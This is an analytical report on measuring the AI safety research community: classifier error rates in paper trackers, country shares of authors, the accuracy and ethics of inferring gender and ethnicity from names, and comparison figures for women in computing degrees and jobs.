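Silva got almost the same shares from ten conferences: 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The match is reassuring, but the two projects are far from independent. They cover many of the same papers, sort them into nearly identical categories and both use DeepSeek language models. If those models tend to misclassify some other kind of paper as safety research, both projects will have made the same error.

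The tracker also ranks organisations, and the order depends on who gets credit for a joint paper. If each paper counts only for the organisation that led it, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If a paper counts for every organisation with an author on it, Google DeepMind comes first with 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Company researchers often co-write or supervise papers that someone else leads, so counting only the lead organisation leaves out much of their work.

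The first ranking also credits a company as leader only if its own authors led the paper, while a fellowship such as MATS can be credited as leader for a mention in the acknowledgements. The tracker's compilers admit that their model was lenient with non-corporate organisations and credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. A map of the field based on lead organisations would therefore place too many of these papers in Berkeley and Montreal.

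The compilers could retrieve the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026, and 150 of them (16%) were linked to a tracked safety organisation or funder. In 2019, five out of nine papers were. The 16% is a lower bound, because the search covered a fixed list of organisations and only part of each paper. The compilers estimate that the search missed about 10% of affiliations. If it missed 10% of the linked papers, the true share would be about 17%.

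This shows much about where safety papers come from, but little about how many researchers have links to the organised community. Suppose every paper had five authors. If nobody wrote more than one paper, and only two authors on each linked paper had a link themselves, 300 of 4,770 people would be linked, or 6%. If all five had a link, and everyone who wrote an unlinked paper wrote two, 750 of 2,760 people would be linked, or 27%. The unlinked papers also don't show whether their authors see themselves as part of the field, which is one of the things people dispute about its membership.

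### What a small error rate does to a rare category

Any program that looks for safety papers will make mistakes. Because most papers are about something else, wrongly flagging even a small share of them can add many errors to the results. Suppose 4.2% of papers are about safety, and a classifier finds 90% of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (its false-positive rate). Out of 10,000 papers, 420 are about safety, and the classifier flags 378 of them. It also flags about 96 of the other 9,580, so about 20% of the 474 flagged papers are not about safety.

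For a true share p, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the general formula is

share of flagged papers that are wrong = f(1 − p) ÷ (sp + f(1 − p))

The same classifier would do much worse in the field's early years.

| True share of safety papers | Correctly flagged per 10,000 | Wrongly flagged per 10,000 | Flagged papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 27 | 100 | 79% |
| 4.2% | 378 | 96 | 20% |
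| 8.3% | 747 | 92 | 11% |

These error rates are assumptions, and the tracker's data suggest that its false-positive rate was lower, at least at first. A rate of 1% would have produced about 27 false positives among the 2,701 papers from 2019, but the model flagged only nine papers. Even if all nine were false positives, the rate was only 0.33%. At that rate and a true share of 4.2%, about 8% of flagged papers would be false positives, instead of 20%. The rate may have risen since, because far more papers now discuss language models and use terms from safety research.

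Someone who knows the error rates can correct the total:

true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f)

With the assumed rates, a flagged share of 4.2% would mean a true share of 3.6%. But the formula doesn't identify which papers were wrongly flagged, so their authors stay in the data. If 15% of authors on real safety papers and 40% of authors on wrongly flagged papers were in China, and a fifth of all authors in the data came from wrongly flagged papers, the reported share in China would be 20%.

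The Emerging Technology Observatory tested its safety classifier against human labels. Humans had labelled about 73% of the articles it flagged as safety research, and it found about 80% of all the safety articles in the test. The share of correct flags could be lower across all AI research, because staff chose some of the test articles from places where safety research was likely to appear. The human labels were also imperfect, as two people who labelled the same 256 articles agreed on 75% of them.

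Silva's first pass flagged 3,172 papers as safety research, and a second, more careful pass removed many false positives, leaving 2,182. To test the results, Silva used an unrelated language model to repeat both passes on a sample. The two models agreed closely on which papers to keep in the first pass (a kappa of 0.89), but only moderately on whether safety or ethics was a main aim (0.46). One of the study's authors then settled the disagreements by hand and found that the original model should have dropped 18 of the 30 papers disputed in the first pass.

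How a study defines safety can affect its results more than classification errors do. Silva matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, and the first pass put only 27% in Silva's safety category. Most of the rest went under reliability or general machine learning, because Silva's definition covers risks from highly capable systems and excludes, for example, robustness in narrow image classifiers. Two lists of safety authors drawn from the same conferences could therefore have few names in common, even if neither classifier made errors.

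### Where the authors work

The most detailed country figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page, which covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and uses full counting. The table shows the six leading countries. The last column covers the most-cited tenth of articles.

| Country | Articles | Share | Growth, 2019 to 2024 | Share of top-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
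| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 4% |

The ratio of American to Chinese articles is 1.7 to 1 over the whole period, but it fell rapidly. If each country's output rose by a constant number of articles a year, the ratio was about 3.7 to 1 in 2019 and 1.3 to 1 in 2024. Both estimates imply a much larger Chinese share than the staff lists, which put less than 2% of technical staff in mainland China. The data also leave out articles published only in Chinese, so the true Chinese total is higher.

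These percentages are shares of all articles, including those with no known country. An American share of 21% implies a total of about 56,000 articles, and the ten leading countries account for at most 57% of them. The others come from other countries or have no country recorded, but the page doesn't give the split. If 30% of all articles had no country recorded, the United States would have 30% of the articles with a known country and China 17%.

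An older edition, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, gives very different figures for 2018 to 2023, when 30% of roughly 45,000 articles had an American author and 12% had a Chinese one. The difference between the editions is weak evidence that the American share has collapsed. The two periods have five years in common, and 30% of 45,000 is about 13,500 articles with an American author, more than in the newer edition. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised that number.

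Changes in the data better explain the difference between the two editions. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new system for identifying authors' institutions, which corrected old errors and lowered some publication counts. The project also lost about 7% of its publications when it dropped Web of Science, a commercial source, though it found that the loss was fairly even across regions. The Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the figures for 2019 to 2024 build on these changes. Comparing the two editions therefore reveals very little about where safety research moved between them.

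The other caution is that the definition of AI safety is broad, which the Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* describes as deliberate. It includes robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, but usually leaves out public policy. The ten companies that publish the most under this definition include IBM, Amazon and Robert Bosch, the German engineering firm, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The country shares cover everyone working on making AI dependable, and people worried about catastrophic risk may be distributed quite differently across countries.

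Nobody seems to have published country shares for the narrower collections. The tracker's list of 2,328 papers and COMET's affiliations are both public, and matching them by title would give a first estimate for papers that are also on arXiv. The estimate would leave out institutions for which COMET has no registry entry.

### A database built from citations

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a paper database released in March 2026. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first found about 350 safety papers by searching for them and for existing lists. The compiler then gathered around 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and Claude read about 3,000 that it was confident were about safety. The database now has nearly 4,000 entries, with authors, years, summaries and tags.

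This method can find preprints that a conference tracker misses because it doesn't depend on a fixed list of conferences. Its weakness is the starting list. A group that works on similar problems but cites other literature may never reach three citations to the starting papers, and a paper from 2020 can cite only the ones that already existed. The compiler acknowledges the bias towards the original 350 and the likely gaps in 2020 and 2021. A country table based on the database would partly reflect whose work the starting papers had influenced.

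The search also did poorly at finding research published outside the usual channels. A commenter suggested adding Distill, an online journal known for interpretability research, and the website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes. The compiler replied that the database seemed to have nothing from Distill and to lack two papers from the Anthropic site. The compiler had not found a good systematic way to collect blog posts and was working on adding them from an existing dataset. Until those posts are added, the database will miss most people who write only on LessWrong.

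### Researchers who leave no paper trail

Companies decide what their staff can publish, so a company can publish fewer papers even as its safety team grows. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published research on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They mention a news report that the company may be holding back papers for competitive reasons, and they give its shift towards product work as another likely cause. Someone using papers to track the size of the company's workforce could mistake either change for people leaving.

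Some specialities are also nearly absent from the main conferences. Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk make up only 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%. Organisations such as METR and the AI Security Institute employ many people to test for dangerous capabilities, but much of their work appears in reports instead. Interpretability alone has 761 papers, so a list of conference authors would greatly overstate its share of the technical workforce. Conference lists also miss policy researchers, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's much larger collection wouldn't add them, because its definition excludes most of their work.

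Affiliations are no better than online profiles at showing nationality. An Indian doctoral student at Berkeley counts towards the United States, and a British professor at Tsinghua counts towards China. The notes on the Emerging Technology Observatory's country table mention missing information about "author nationality", but the table counts the locations of authors' organisations. Fellowships can also make those locations misleading. Someone who spends 12 weeks at MATS and then goes home to Brazil may publish the resulting paper with a Berkeley affiliation, and if it is their only paper, the data will continue to place them in Berkeley.

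## Inferring gender and ethnicity from names

Papers list their authors' names and institutions, but not their gender or ethnicity. Anyone who wants to know the gender or ethnicity of people on an author list or staff page usually has to estimate it from their names. Researchers have done this for millions of scientific papers, and some published gender figures for machine learning come from the same methods. The estimates are accurate for some names and close to guesswork for others, including many Chinese names.

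### From a name to a label

A gender tool starts from records of people whose gender is known, such as American birth registrations or social media profiles. For each first name, it calculates the share of people with that name who are women. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, use the example of Leslie. If 77% of the Leslies in the records are women, the tool gives any new Leslie a 77% probability of being a woman.

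The user then chooses a threshold. A 50% threshold labels every Leslie a woman, which is wrong for 23% of the Leslies in the records, while a 90% threshold labels every Leslie "unknown". A higher threshold prevents some mistakes but leaves more people unlabelled. In 2013, West and colleagues accepted only names that were at least 95% male or 95% female in US records. They could label 73% of about 3 million authorships, according to *Gender Prediction Methods Based on First Names with genderizeR*.

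The people in a tool's name records can differ from the people on the list being classified. A name like Leslie, which is 77% female in the general population, will be less so in a male-dominated field. Suppose women are half of the people in the records but a fifth of the field, and a person's first name has no effect on whether they enter it. The odds that a Leslie is a woman then fall from 77:23 to (77 × 0.2):(23 × 0.8), or about 15:18. A Leslie in that field has a 46% chance of being a woman, so the tool's "female" label would be wrong more often than right.

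Someone who needs only the share of women can add up the probabilities instead of labeling each person, so that ten Leslies count as 7.7 women instead of 10. Lockhart and colleagues recommend this for totals. It avoids counting every Leslie as a woman, but it carries over the gender balance of the records behind the probabilities. For example, a list might have 900 authors with unambiguous names and 100 with names that are evenly split in the general population. If women are 20% of both groups, adding up the probabilities gives 180 + 50 = 230 women, or 23%. Ignoring the ambiguous names gives the correct 20%, but only because the two groups have the same gender balance.

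### How often gender tools are wrong

*Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (Santamaría and Mihaljević, 2018) tested five tools on the names of 5,779 academic authors. Earlier researchers had established the authors' gender, mostly through web searches. The table shows the share of names that each tool mislabelled or left blank, by name origin. The company behind NamSor, one of the five tools, estimated the origins.

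| Tool | European names | African names | Asian names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender API | 3% | 5% | 18% |
| NamSor | 3% | 6% | 35% |
| Genderize | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| NameAPI | 8% | 15% | 38% |
| gender-guesser | 8% | 24% | 52% |

A tool can look accurate by leaving difficult names blank. The free program gender-guesser mislabelled only 2.6% of the names it classified, the lowest rate of the five tools, but it left 20% of all names blank. Stricter thresholds similarly reduced Gender API's error rate on classified names from 5% to 0.9%, but left up to a quarter of names blank.

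Santamaría and Mihaljević relied on other people's judgments of each author's gender, but Lockhart and colleagues asked the authors themselves. They emailed everyone with a listed address who had recently published in sociology, economics or communication journals, and 19,924 people (14%) took the survey. Genderize, the most popular tool, was wrong for 4.6% of the people it labelled, and about 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It mislabelled 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. Large differences between groups remained even with a 99% confidence threshold.

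Writing Chinese names in the Latin alphabet loses information that the characters carry, so more data would not solve this problem. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of two Mandarin names, one masculine and one feminine, that both become "Zhang Wei" in an English-language journal.

*Inferring gender from first names* (VanHelene, Khatri and colleagues, 2024) tested Genderize and Gender API on a larger set of 32,968 cancer trial authors. Each tool identified the correct gender for about 96% of them, but for fewer than 82% of those working in South Korea, China, Singapore or Taiwan. The 96% figure is probably a best case, because 46% of the authors whose gender the trial database did not record had an affiliation in one of those four places, compared with 3% of the authors in the test.

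The tools have improved, though unevenly. When VanHelene and colleagues repeated the 2018 test, Genderize got 92.5% of names right, up from 86% in the original results, while Gender API rose only from 92.1% to 92.8%. VanHelene and colleagues report larger gains because they quote lower starting scores than those in the 2018 tables.

Genderize returned no result for two-part first names written with a space, so a Korean or Chinese author's result could depend on whether a journal printed the name as one word or two.

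A tool's score on one dataset is a poor guide to its performance on another. *Do more heads imply better performance?* (2026) cites an earlier test in which NamSor misclassified about 2% of names, but in the paper's own check, the tool matched the known gender for only 337 of 384 authors (88%). In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), NamSor and Genderize gave different results for 3% of English names and 13% of Persian ones.

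Agreement between tools is weak evidence that they are right. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) used four tools and treated their similar results as a sign that its findings do not depend on any one of them. But Genderize and at least two of the others recognised Eastern names much less often than Western ones, so their results could be similar because they share this weakness.

### Correcting the share of women

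Researchers who know a tool's error rates can calculate how far those errors distort the overall figure. Here, sensitivity is the share of women the tool labels as women, and specificity is the share of men it labels as men.

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

In VanHelene and colleagues' test, Genderize labelled 3.2% of women as men and 1.9% of men as women, so its sensitivity was 96.8% and its specificity 98.1%. In a field that is 20% women, it would report

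0.20 × 0.968 + 0.80 × 0.019 = 0.209

or 20.9%. The tool overstates the share of women even though it mislabels women more often than men, because the field has four times as many men to mislabel. Rearranging the formula recovers the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers, (0.209 + 0.981 − 1) ÷ (0.968 + 0.981 − 1) = 0.20. This is the correction used for wrongly flagged safety papers, written in different terms.

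The next table applies the first formula to error rates from the three studies, counting only names that the tool labelled.

| Source of error rates | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women | Reported if truth is 10% | Reported if truth is 20% | Reported if truth is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize, Santamaría and Mihaljević | 4.0% | 5.6% | 15% | 24% | 42% |
| Gender API, Santamaría and Mihaljević | 8.9% | 3.0% | 12% | 21% | 38% |
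| Genderize, VanHelene and colleagues | 3.2% | 1.9% | 11% | 21% | 40% |
| Genderize on Chinese authors, Lockhart and colleagues | 43% | 13% | 17% | 22% | 31% |

For Chinese authors, the reported share of women rises by only about 13 percentage points when the true share rises by 30. At a true share of 20%, the reported share is almost right, but only because the number of men labelled as women nearly equals the number of women labelled as men. Almost half of the people labelled as women are men, so comparing women's and men's research topics using these labels would be close to worthless.

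The correction is also sensitive to the assumed error rates when they are this high. Suppose the tool reports 21.8% women among Chinese authors. With a 13% error rate for men, the corrected share is 20%. If the rate for these men is actually 10%, the corrected share is 25%. Lockhart and colleagues warn that getting exact error rates for a new population would require repeating a survey like theirs.

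### When a third of the names have no label

The correction covers only people whom the tool labelled. Suppose the tool correctly labels 2,000 of the 3,000 authors on a list, 20% of them as women, and leaves the other 1,000 blank, most of whom have Chinese names. The estimated share of women on the whole list then depends on a guess about the unlabelled people, as with the MATS alumni who did not answer a survey.

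| Women among the 1,000 unlabelled authors | Women on the whole list |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 23.3% |
| 40% | 26.7% |
| 100% | 46.7% |

Dropping the blanks, the usual practice, is equivalent to choosing the 20% row. The names provide no evidence for that choice, since the gender balance of AI research in China could easily differ from that in the United States or Europe.

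A third is a high but possible share to leave blank. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) found that about half of the names from mainland China, South Korea and Taiwan were difficult to classify from the first name. At that rate, a third of the list would be blank only if two thirds of its authors came from those places. With a more cautious tool that leaves nine in ten such names blank, 37% would be enough.

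Leaving some authors unlabelled can also hide a trend. If women are 20% of labelled authors and 30% of unlabelled ones, and the unlabelled share grows from a tenth to a third as more Chinese researchers join, women's true share rises from 21% to 23% while the reported share stays at 20%.

### Language models as name classifiers

Language models might handle a wider range of names because they are trained on text about people from many countries. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested this in *Who Gets Counted?* on 10,000 Chinese first names in Latin letters, using records of how many men and women had each name. They chose equal numbers of mostly female and mostly male names, and deliberately included many ambiguous ones.

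| Tool | Names labelled | Labels that matched the name's majority gender |
|---|---|---|
| Genderize | 79% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 85% |

The two language models look more accurate mainly because they labelled the easier names. On the 735 names that both Haiku and Genderize labelled, each got 85.4% right. Gemini was still more accurate than Genderize on the names they both labelled, at 88% against 81%. In a trial on 200 names, one rewording of the request raised the share that Haiku labelled from 8% to 100% but lowered its accuracy from 94% to 55%.

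The names that the models labelled were far from a random sample. Half of the names in the test belong mostly to women, but Pipal and colleagues' figures imply that about 82% of Gemini's labels and 69% of Haiku's were "female". Dropping the names that the models left blank would therefore make the share of women among Chinese authors look much higher than it is.

These were small models from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but any model is limited by how much a name reveals about gender. Even a tool that always chose the more common gender for each of the 10,000 names would be right for only about 80% of the people who have them. The task is far easier for a mostly Western group. On a sample of authors cited in political science journals, the language models and the older tools all matched a human coder on at least 97% of the names they labelled.

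*Exploring the Role of Women in Hugging Face Organizations* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to infer the gender of members of organisations on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, from their names and locations. It labelled each member as male, female or unknown.

### Ethnicity from surnames and addresses

Ethnicity tools work similarly but usually start from surnames. The US Census Bureau publishes the racial mix of about 162,000 surnames. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022) reports that 94% of people named Rodriguez are Hispanic and 92% of people named Washington are Black, while people named Lee are 44% Asian, 37% White, 17% Black and 2% Hispanic.

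Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the standard American method, adds the person's place of residence:

P(group given surname and place) ∝ P(group given surname) × P(place given group)

The symbol ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 100%. Suppose someone with the surname Lee lives in a neighbourhood where Black Americans are four times as likely to live as members of any other group. Black gets a weight of 17 × 4 = 68, against 44 for Asian, 37 for White and 2 for Hispanic. The probability that this person is Black rises from 17% to 45%, and Black replaces Asian as the most likely group.

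The method is least accurate for people whose neighbours differ from them in ethnicity. Dasanaike (2026) explains in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* that it tends to misclassify members of minorities in wealthy areas as White. The method would be even harder to apply to a list of AI safety authors, because papers give an employer's address, not a home address.

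Thresholds cause more problems for ethnicity than for gender. Black and White Americans share many names, a legacy of slavery, so few surnames are as distinctive as Washington. Kozlowski and colleagues applied several methods to 1.6 million US-based authors, and every method with a 90% threshold severely undercounted Black authors. They recommend adding up probabilities instead. But they had no self-reported data and used a sum of probabilities as their benchmark, so the study could not show how accurate such sums are.

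Pipal and colleagues checked estimates of race from names against North Carolina's voter file, which records the race that voters report. In their sample, 25% of voters were Black. Adding up probabilities based on surnames alone gave an estimate that was off by 10 percentage points. Including the voter's county or neighbourhood cut the error to 3 points or less, and a program trained on the full names of American voters came within 0.3 points. Labels from Claude Haiku put the share at 9.7%, because the model left three quarters of Black voters without a label.

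Dasanaike reports a better result for language models. Gemini 3 Flash labelled 84% of 10,000 Florida voters correctly, compared with 68% for BISG. Part of the gap comes from the models' access to first names, which BISG ignored in this test. GPT-4o scored 78.5% with full names but 70% with surnames alone, barely ahead of BISG. Pipal and colleagues made a fairer comparison because they tested Haiku against a tool that also uses full names, and Haiku had no advantage on the voters that both tools labelled.

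The models could also have memorised voter records, which some states publish online. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gives evidence against this. Accuracy held up for people who registered after the models' training data ended, and for invented names that appear in no voter file.

### Why American categories fail abroad

US census categories describe groups in American society. A researcher in Beijing, another in Bangalore and a third whose grandparents moved from Korea to California would all count as Asian. Someone called Rodriguez who works in Madrid would probably count as Hispanic, a minority in the United States but not in Spain. When Lockhart and colleagues offered American categories to an international group of authors, about 6% wrote their own description instead and 3% skipped the question.

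The surname records are also American. Kozlowski and colleagues found no census data for the first author's surname in 19% of articles, even though all these authors worked in the United States. Recent arrivals from abroad are more likely to have surnames missing from the data, so filling the gaps with the average of the known names would probably undercount Asian authors.

Language models can sort names into local categories, but their accuracy varies widely. With Gemini 3 Flash, Dasanaike identified the religious sect of 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters in Lebanon but only 12% of Roman Catholic ones. The same model identified the caste category of 74% of people in land records from the Indian state of Bihar, where many surnames indicate caste, and 57% of village leaders in Rajasthan, where fewer do. Even accurate local figures could not be combined in one table for an international workforce,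 because sect in Lebanon and caste in India are different kinds of category. For AI safety, country of work and country of first degree are probably more useful, and neither requires guessing anyone's identity.

### Objections and the case for using names

Tools that infer gender from names classify everyone as a man or a woman, so even a more accurate tool would not count non-binary people. Of the people who gave their gender in the 2024 EA Survey, 4% were non-binary. A name-based count of the same people would put that share at zero.

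The tools also assign an identity to people who did not ask for one and may never find out. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) argues that linking names to social categories raises problems of validity and ethics, including harm to individuals and groups. Lockhart and colleagues cite research that links misgendering to poor health, and other work in which people judged misgendering by an algorithm more harmful than misgendering by a person. The errors mostly affect groups that are already small or poorly represented. Lockhart and colleagues' first principle is that researchers should sometimes refuse to use these tools.

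Supporters of these methods argue that many disparities would otherwise stay hidden. Gender Gap in Science's *Telling the gender from a name* (2018) accepts that first names are tied to a gender binary but defends inference where important data sources record no gender. Santamaría and Mihaljević agree that asking people is better but consider it unfeasible for large studies of old publications. Kozlowski and colleagues add that probabilities can describe a group without labeling any individual's race.

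That defence is strong for millions of papers going back decades, whose authors nobody could survey, but weaker for a field of a few thousand living people, most of whom can be reached by email. Surveys of researchers often get replies from 15% or fewer, though, whereas names are available for everyone on the list. The two methods can be combined by using the genders people state in a survey to check the tool's error rates.

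### Using names to measure AI safety

It is unclear whether anyone has applied these methods to a list of AI safety authors or staff. Doing so would cost little. In 2024, Genderize offered 1,000 free lookups a day, enough to process all 13,426 authors with at least one safety paper in Roytburg and Miller's collection within two weeks. Pipal and colleagues paid about $28 in total to run roughly 40,000 names through each of two commercial language models.

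For a single overall figure, though, the tool may not be worth using. The compiler could instead draw 400 authors at random from the list and look for pronouns in their biographies, or write and ask them. If everyone could be identified and 20% were women, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, and no correction for mislabelled names would be needed. Some authors would have no biography and would not reply, but the compiler would know how many were missing.

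Inferring gender from names becomes more useful for detailed breakdowns. Separate figures for five research topics in each of four years would need 20 samples of 400, or 8,000 people to look up. Someone compiling the figures could instead run the tool on the whole list and use the 400 checked authors to estimate its error rates. If the tool correctly identified about 90% of women, an estimate of that share based on the 80 women in the sample would be uncertain by 6 or 7 percentage points. The sample would also need enough Chinese names to estimate their error rates separately.

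## Comparison figures from machine learning and computer science

Whether the share of women in AI safety is high or low depends on the comparison group, or baseline. Suppose a reliable survey found that 20% of technical AI safety researchers were women. In 2024, women earned 17.3% of US doctorates in artificial intelligence, 23.8% of those in computer science and 45.6% of those in science and engineering as a whole, according to *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate and sex* from NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science and engineering. The hypothetical 20% would be slightly above the share in artificial intelligence, slightly below that in computer science and less than half that in science and engineering.

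The right baseline depends on the question. The share of women among people with AI doctorates helps show whether safety research attracts fewer women than other work on AI. Someone who wants the field to resemble the people its work affects could reasonably use the general population, which is about half women. But if the field were 20% women, the gap between it and the general population would not show that safety organisations turn women away, because most of that gap already exists among people with the usual qualifications.

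### Where the degree figures come from

The NCSES figures come from the Survey of Earned Doctorates, which students fill in as they approach graduation. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* describes the survey as an annual census of people who earn research doctorates from accredited US institutions. The latest data cover the academic year that ended in June 2024.

A census has no random sampling error, but percentages for small fields still fluctuate from year to year. Women earned 20.4% of AI doctorates in 2023, according to WIA Report's *The Large Gender Gap in Doctoral Awards in Specific Disciplines* (2024). The share fell to 17.3% in 2024, a difference of about nine women among that year's 295 AI graduates. The survey lists "data mining and machine learning" separately, with 220 graduates, of whom 20.9% were women. Someone with a thesis on language models could plausibly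 be counted under that label, AI or computer science. Across all three labels, women were 22.7% of graduates.

The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computing departments in North America, collects its data from departments instead of students. Its *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers 141 of the 226 academic units invited (62%), including eight in Canada. Fewer units responded than in 2024, when 157 did, but the response rate rose from 50% because CRA invited fewer units, down from 314.

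CRA warns that a changing set of respondents can create a false trend, so it bases most of its trends on departments that reported every year since 2020. Only 63 departments did so for doctoral programmes. Its single-year figures include every department that replied.

Women earned 23.6% of computer science doctorates in 2024–25, according to CRA's *Doctoral Programs*. This excludes the 8% of graduates whose gender departments did not report. The government's census found a similar share, 23.8%, a year earlier. The agreement is reassuring because CRA surveys departments, while the government surveys graduates.

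Our World in Data's *Share of women among new artificial intelligence and computer science PhDs* uses figures from the 2022 edition of the Stanford AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on AI, and credits CRA's Taulbee Survey as their origin. The Index's figures therefore cover the same departments as CRA's and can't serve as an independent check on them.

British figures come from the Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA), which compiles student records from universities and colleges. Its *Higher education student enrolments UK* covers enrolments and qualifications by subject, level of study and country of domicile. The 2024/25 release was the third under a new data model. HESA's *Higher Education Student Statistics* notes that no comprehensive quality report followed the 2024/25 collection.

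WISE's *Higher Education Statistics*, which uses the HESA data, reports that women were 27.9% of people who gained a British computing qualification in 2024/25. Of the 19,565 women who gained one, 12,845, or about two thirds, did so at postgraduate level. That postgraduate figure was 3,550 in 2020, so most of the recent growth in the number of women gaining computing qualifications has been at that level.

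BCS, the British professional body for IT, reports a much lower figure in *Women closing the gap in computing degrees is positive news*: women made up 19.6% of UK 18-year-olds accepted onto computing degrees. The 27.9% covers people of any age or nationality when they finish their degrees. Because the two figures describe largely different people, the gap of 8 percentage points is not good evidence that women's share rises during a degree. BCS also reports a ratio of 3.9 men to each woman, which would make women 20.4% of the intake, so the two BCS figures may not cover exactly the same group.

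### AI workers, authors and conference attendees

Degree figures cover people entering research, while a common figure for the AI workforce is 22% women. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* takes this figure mainly from a 2024 analysis of public professional profiles by Interface, a European think tank. In the same body of work, women make up 15% of senior executives in AI.

Counts based on LinkedIn or similar sites usually identify AI workers by their job titles and the skills they list. This method can include a marketing analyst who took a machine learning course and leave out a researcher who never updates her profile. It also distorts the gender balance if men and women describe themselves differently. Suppose 1,000 men and 400 women do the same AI work, and 60% of the men but 45% of the women list enough AI skills to qualify. The count would include 600 men and 180 women, so women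 would make up 23% of the total instead of 29%. The people doing the count usually have to infer gender as well.

*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* has the opposite problem, with good data on gender but an unrepresentative sample. This pilot survey of how people in AI experience their workplaces ran from November 2023 to March 2024, and 796 of the 1,260 people who started it finished. Groups such as Women in Machine Learning, Black in AI and Queer in AI shared it through their mailing lists, and the organisers promoted it at NeurIPS 2023 with "spin the wheel" games. To attract more men and other majority groups, they offered ten $100 gift cards and asked senior people at Apple, Google and Google DeepMind to encourage their teams to take part.

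Women were 60.6% of everyone who finished the survey (the 64% given earlier excludes people whose gender is unknown). If women are 22% of the AI workforce, they were about seven times as likely as men to take part. The organisers had expected such a skew. They wanted to compare the experiences of different groups, and a large number of women is useful for that, but the skew makes the percentage unusable as a baseline.

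Conference author lists cover active researchers more directly, and the best gender figures come from the author surveys described earlier. Around one in ten of the authors AI Impacts invited in 2023 were women, and the 2019 survey's check on non-respondents implied a similar share. Both lists were international and included many people from companies, so they can't be treated as the next career stage after an American doctorate.

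A conference's attendee survey covers yet another group. A paper may have five authors, only one of whom attends to present it, and some attendees, such as recruiters and students, have not written one. Optional surveys also miss people who don't respond, a problem that collecting gender data at registration would mostly avoid.

### Women's share at successive stages

In the table, the rows for both the US and Canada come from CRA, including its *Bachelor’s Programs* and *Faculty Demographics*. The rows for the US alone come from NCSES.

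| Stage | Women | Year | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science bachelor's degrees | 25.1% | 2024–25 | US and Canada |
| Computing qualifications at all levels | 27.9% | 2024–25 | UK |
| Applications for computing doctorates | 23.8% | 2025 | US and Canada |
| Computer science doctorates | 23.6% | 2024–25 | US and Canada |
| AI doctorates | 17.3% | 2023–24 | US |
| Postdoctoral researchers in computing | 27.6% | 2025 | US and Canada |
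| Assistant professors in computing | 28.3% | 2025 | US and Canada |
| Full professors in computing | 20.3% | 2025 | US and Canada |
| Authors invited to AI Impacts' survey | About 10% | 2023 | International |
| AI workers with public profiles | About 22% | 2024 | International |

Each row of the table describes different people, so the differences between rows don't measure how many women leave the field. Most of today's full professors graduated decades ago, when the gender balance was different. Among departments that reported every year, women's share of full professors rose from 16.1% in 2020 to 20.1% in 2025. Women are also a larger share of assistant professors than of new doctorates, which would be hard to explain if the rows followed one group over time.

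Women hold 34% of teaching professorships in computing but 22.5% of researcher posts, a category that excludes postdoctoral researchers. CRA's 26.4% figure for all academic roles would therefore be a poor comparison for a safety organisation that employs only researchers.

### Temporary visas and US ethnicity figures

Another problem with American figures on ethnicity is that they often leave out students on temporary visas, who earn most of the country's computing doctorates. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate, citizenship status, ethnicity* counts 2,595 computing doctorates in 2024. Of these, 1,498 went to temporary visa holders, 964 to US citizens and permanent residents, and the rest to people whose citizenship is unknown. It breaks down only the citizens and permanent residents by ethnicity.

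| Group | Computing doctorates | Share of citizens and permanent residents | Share of all recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 533 | 55% | 21% |
| Asian | 216 | 22% | 8% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 64 | 7% | 2% |
| Black or African American | 57 | 6% | 2% |
| Temporary visa holders of any ethnicity | 1,498 | – | 58% |

The last column gives minimum shares for the four ethnic groups, because some visa holders also belong to them. If a tenth of visa holders were White, White graduates would be about 28% of everyone whose citizenship is known, half the 55% in the usual breakdown, which covers only citizens and permanent residents. An international AI safety organisation with 55% White staff would then match the usual breakdown but have about twice the White share of the whole graduating class.

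The survey asks visa holders about their ethnicity. NCSES's *Female research doctorate recipients, by ethnicity, race, and citizenship status* includes visa holders in totals for all subjects combined. A new table could therefore give the breakdown for computing without adding a question to the survey.

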